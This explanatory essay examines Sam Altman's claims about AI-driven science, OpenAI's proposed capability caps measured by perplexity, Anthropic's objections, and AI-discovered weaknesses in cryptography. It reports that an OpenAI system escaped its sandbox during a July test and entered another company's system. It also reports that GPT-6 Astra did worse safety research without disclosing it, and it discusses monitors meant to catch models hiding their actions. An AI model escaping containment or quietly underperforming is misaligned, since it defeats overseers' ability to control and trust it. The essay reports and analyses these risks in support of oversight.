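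Biology explains only part of the delay. Insilico had the main Phase 2a results in late 2024, but the first Phase 3 patient didn't get the drug until nearly two years later. Between trials, companies have to raise money, plan the next trial, agree on it with regulators and recruit hospitals. AI could help with much of this.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that people can cut such delays. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the US regulator authorised it eleven months later. The company had heavy government funding, started each stage before finishing the last, and made doses before it knew whether they worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers showed up within months. Still, design took less than 1% of the time, so a faster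 AI designer would have saved two days at most.

AI could help medicine more by finding drugs that are less likely to fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Rentosertib can't show whether this will happen, even if it succeeds, because it is only one drug and conventional methods produce some successes too.

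### Chips and electricity

When asked at ADIPEC to name the one challenge he faced, Altman answered, "Energy." He expected almost every other cost of AI to fall as models became more efficient and robots improved chip factories and assembled racks of computers. But "atoms are still atoms", he said in remarks quoted by IT Business Net, and the cost and supply of AI would depend largely on the physical world that has to power it.

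He was talking to energy producers on the day his company signed a deal with one, so the answer was convenient. But he had been saying similar things for a long time. In his June 2025 essay, Altman called intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress", and that October he and Cowen discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips (transcript at Conversations with Tyler). In July 2026, he listed transistors first and electricity second among the physical bottlenecks, and admitted that he had badly underestimated how much computing AI would need, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈：别指望AI开启每周4小时工作制* (茄子, 2026). He may have put energy first in Abu Dhabi because of the audience.

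IT Business Net cites estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 by 2030, around 3% of global demand. If the computing available for research grew at the same rate as that electricity use, it would only double in five years. Most of any hundredfold increase would have to come from better chips and more efficient models.

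Local limits on electricity can matter more than the global total. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*, identifies grid capacity as a constraint on data centres in Europe. A company with enough money and chips may still have to wait for a grid connection.

AI might help to solve the energy problem it causes. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in Abu Dhabi that AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world". The IEA estimates that existing AI applications, such as those that monitor grids and equipment, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035 (about 3,600 terawatt-hours), almost four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. But these savings are not certain, and some of them, such as a factory burning less gas, wouldn't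 give data centres new power lines.

For the hardest mathematics, though, computing power isn't as scarce as this suggests. According to Federalna's *Altman* (2026), a Bosnian report on the ADIPEC speech, Altman said that the world now uses about 100,000 tokens per person a month. For 8.2 billion people that is 820 trillion tokens, enough for about 6,000 efforts the size of the one that settled Navier–Stokes. The largest institutional users each use about 500 billion tokens a month, enough for nearly four such efforts. This comparison somewhat overstates what AI companies could do, because a token from OpenAI's best internal model probably takes far more computing than one from an ordinary chatbot. But it suggests that they could already work on many famous problems at once if they took computing power away from their customers.

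It is unclear how long the shortage will last, and Altman has been both pessimistic and optimistic about it. In an interview at Stanford, he said that in some sense it would last as long as AI kept improving, because demand would probably grow faster than the supply of hardware (李, in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*). In December, he said that planned construction could ease the pressure on data centres. Both statements could be true if scientific research gets much more computing power than it has now but still has to compete for it with everyone who wants a cheap personal assistant.

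### Checking and absorbing the results

Experts take many years to train, and building more data centres won't produce more of them. OpenAI's flood of mathematics papers in October was an early sign of this shortage. Suppose a mathematician used to spend 1,000 hours on a paper and a referee spent 40 hours checking it, so checking was about 4% of the work. If AI writes the paper in three hours, the total falls from 1,040 hours to 43, and checking becomes 93% of it. The process is then 24 times as fast, and even instant writing would make it only 26 times as fast.

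Formal proof can remove most of this bottleneck. If a computer checks the proof and a person spends one hour making sure the formal statement is the right one, the paper takes four hours, and the process is 260 times as fast as before. These hours are only illustrative, but they show why automatic checking could matter more for the pace of mathematics than a model that writes proofs even faster. They don't include the time other mathematicians need to understand the result, which may be much longer.

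Journals in other fields have no equivalent of Lean. A referee can spot a bad argument in a biology paper but can't tell by reading whether the experiment would work a second time. If papers arrive twice as fast as referees can review them, the backlog will grow by a year's worth of reviewing every year. Journals could shorten the queue by using AI referees or being much more selective about what they review, but an AI referee may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the paper, and a selective editor may turn away the most unusual work.

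### Which fields could move fast

The fields with the most room to speed up are those where the slowest necessary step is short.

| Field | A step that AI can't easily skip | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Checking a proof or testing a program | Minutes to days |
| Cell biology | Growing cells | Days to weeks |
| Chip design | Making a test chip | A few months |
| Materials for turbines | Finding out how a part holds up under heat and stress | Months to years |
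| Ageing in mice | Waiting for the mice to grow old | Two to three years |
| Drugs for slow diseases | Treating patients and following them up | A year or more for each large trial |

A hundredfold speed-up is plausible in parts of mathematics and computer science, where a computer can run the whole loop of proposing and testing ideas. Theoretical physicists could also derive results much faster, but they would still have to wait for an experiment to show which theory describes the world. AI could speed up only part of the work on the better turbines Altman hopes for. It could propose a new alloy in an afternoon, and a laboratory could perhaps make a sample that week, but an engineer would want to know what thousands of hours of heat do to the alloy before putting it in a power station.

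The speedup in medicine will vary a lot from one disease to another. Altman told the podcast's hosts that the common cold would become a thing of the past, and a trial of a cold treatment could be quick, because a cold lasts about a week. But people would accept very little risk from a drug for such a mild illness, so the trial would have to be large enough to find rare side effects. For slow diseases like pulmonary fibrosis, better planning and faster regulators might halve the time from idea to treatment, but a hundredfold cut isn't realistic as long as doctors have to watch patients for a year to learn whether a drug works.

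## What dangers does Altman see, and what limits has he proposed?

Altman welcomes faster science, but he thinks speed becomes dangerous in AI research, which has no built-in delay comparable to a clinical trial. A trial delays a drug, but it also catches mistakes before millions of people take it. An AI company can train a model and use it to help design the next one before anyone outside knows the first one exists.

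Altman (2026) had already raised this worry in April 2026, in *Our principles*. He wrote that discovering new science could greatly improve everyone's quality of life. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. His examples of dangers included a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen.

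By September he had a firmer rule. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. He also said he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon, which is the clearest evidence that his surprise in November was real. He said OpenAI's biggest wake-up call came during a test in July, when one of its systems escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, got into another company's system and came back with an answer.

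In both the proof and the escape, a system kept trying until it found an approach that worked. Almost any approach is fine in mathematics as long as the proof is correct, but many are off limits on a computer network.

### "On the eve of the singularity"

Altman said on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". The remark does not reliably indicate a date, because ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) had reported in July that, according to him, the singularity was already here.

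Sanders quotes Altman as saying his confidence was "not super-high" that we could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people. By "full" he presumably meant AI improving itself with little or no human direction, which goes well beyond the help that AI now gives researchers. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He gave no probability, so it's unclear whether he thinks a disaster is likely, or unlikely but still too probable to risk.

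Speed matters because people need time to find out what a model does before it helps to build its successor. But even slow progress could eventually produce a model that nobody understands. Altman therefore also wants to limit how smart models become relative to people, so that people can follow what is happening and make good predictions. He doesn't think the limit has to be permanent. In 凤凰网's translation, he expects people to get smarter, either because machines explain things better or through biological discoveries and brain interfaces. Some of the discoveries he hopes for could make it safe to raise the limit.

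Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman called himself a natural-born tech accelerationist and said he regretted having to back a cap. It is unclear who he thinks should impose it. In Sanders's account, he calls on governments to do so, but in the Chinese translation he says only that society will eventually want a limit.

### The proposal of 30 November

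Altman had set out the idea a week earlier with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give one reason for both building AI and limiting it, which is that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In practice, companies might train models up to an agreed score, then stop until they could show that their monitors reliably catch a model hiding what it is doing.

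The limits have to be shared because a company that stops alone falls behind. OpenAI says pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Two companies might both prefer stopping together to racing, but race anyway because each fears being the only one to stop. An agreement solves this only if each can tell whether the other is keeping to it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

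EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that in an interview on 18 November, Altman said he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but differed on the risks and safeguards.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants companies to wait for some time after training a new model before they use it to develop stronger AI. Altman said on the podcast that common limits seemed more important to him than letting everybody use a model before it does automated research. If each generation of models takes six months and companies wait two months after each, progress continues at three-quarters of its usual pace. A cap doesn't slow companies down until they reach it, but then they have to stop until the safeguards are ready. So a cap gives better protection if the safeguards turn out to be very hard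 to build, provided it is set at the right level.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, it is:

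$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

The table shows two models predicting the same three tokens.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 1/64 | 4 |
| Better model | 80% | 50% | 31.25% | 1/8 | 2 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

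Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most other AI techniques mainly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. This is plausible because prediction can require understanding. For example, working out what a proof shows helps a great deal in predicting its last line.

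OpenAI also published its own scores. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The typical probability of the correct token rose only from about 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, and the models that could do new mathematics.

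This makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Even if companies agreed to stop at 0.70, they wouldn't know what a model with that score could do. The proposal is also for a limit relative to people, and perplexity has no human reference point.

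In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He may be right, but a safety limit needs only a number that rises or falls reliably with the abilities people are worried about, not a theory of intelligence.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that perplexity is such a number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, he praised Pachocki's article and shared Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

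It misses everything that a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his comparison of four older OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| Model | Anthropic's capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | About 0.904 |
| o1 | 142.5 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| o3 | 149 | About the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |

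A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. This is a serious flaw in a limit meant to cover discovery machines, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

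Perplexity is also easy to game. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the score gets worse but the model doesn't, at almost no cost. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 25. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20 longer ones, their losses per token are 1 and 1.25, so the second looks weaker. Measuring loss per letter would fix this problem, but not differences in the text each company uses for the test.

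Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". A model can learn behaviour that its designers didn't want if that behaviour gets a high score. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. The next models could then improve very suddenly once the limit rose.

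These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what Altman fears, but it's hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic.

Limiting computing power instead would probably be less effective. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, so a limit at that level wouldn't have affected them.

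Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. The secrecy is reasonable because a model could memorise a published test. But an independent organisation could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks.

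### When the discovery is a weakness in encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but finding the two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer. When the factors are hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can find them in a reasonable time by any publicly known method. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but people trust the system because many experts have tried to break it and failed.

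Factoring suits AI search because a computer can check a proposed pair of factors exactly and almost instantly by multiplying them. Unlike a new drug, a new attack on encryption needs no factory or clinical trial before someone can use it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

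The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies named no algorithm and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they found the flaws. They have also restricted access to the findings. Outsiders therefore can't check this result as they can check a proof, though the US government took it seriously enough to issue a public warning on 2 December.

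That warning was confusing because the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement from three government bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. Even a weakness that nobody can exploit today therefore matters for information that must stay secret for years.

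*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, as reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice (2026), the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

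Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but shouldn't slow down. She reasoned that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

Suppose it takes two years to replace a weak system, and a hostile government will find the weakness on its own in one year. If a careful company finds it today and warns everyone, people are exposed for one year, but if the company pauses for six months first, they are exposed for 18 months. A pause makes more sense once the warning is out and people are already replacing their systems, especially if the hostile government could get the attack only by stealing it. Even then, Goldwasser's argument seems very strong for research on the new standards, because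 it would be much better to find any weakness in them before everyone has switched.

Altman expects the government to take charge of this work. On the podcast, he said that designing stronger encryption involves working out how someone might attack it, and that the same attacks may well work on older systems. He thinks the government has reasonably decided that it should control who sees what and when. His own proposal of 30 November includes far less outside control.

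### Are the limits too weak or too convenient?

Some critics think Altman and Brockman proposed almost nothing. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls their post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is close to the truth, because the proposal as written sets no numerical limit and gives nobody the power to refuse. A limit that rises over time could still be a real one if someone other than the company judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

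That judge would also have to check any safety research done by AI, because OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for AI laws "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI's proposal is open to the same suspicion, because the companies would choose the test and grade themselves, and a smaller rival might be unable to afford the required safeguards. But a cap on capability affects the most advanced company first and gives the others time to catch up, so it's an odd choice for a market leader that only wants to protect its position. It would make more sense for a company that expected to lose its lead.

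People who fear too much regulation can fairly say that a cap would delay discoveries. A year's halt would set mathematics back a lot but would barely delay a drug already in a year-long trial. Companies could also keep running their existing models, which Altman says can make new discoveries.

That also means a cap on future models wouldn't remove the dangers of current ones. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in cryptography with existing models, and people could still use those models to find more.
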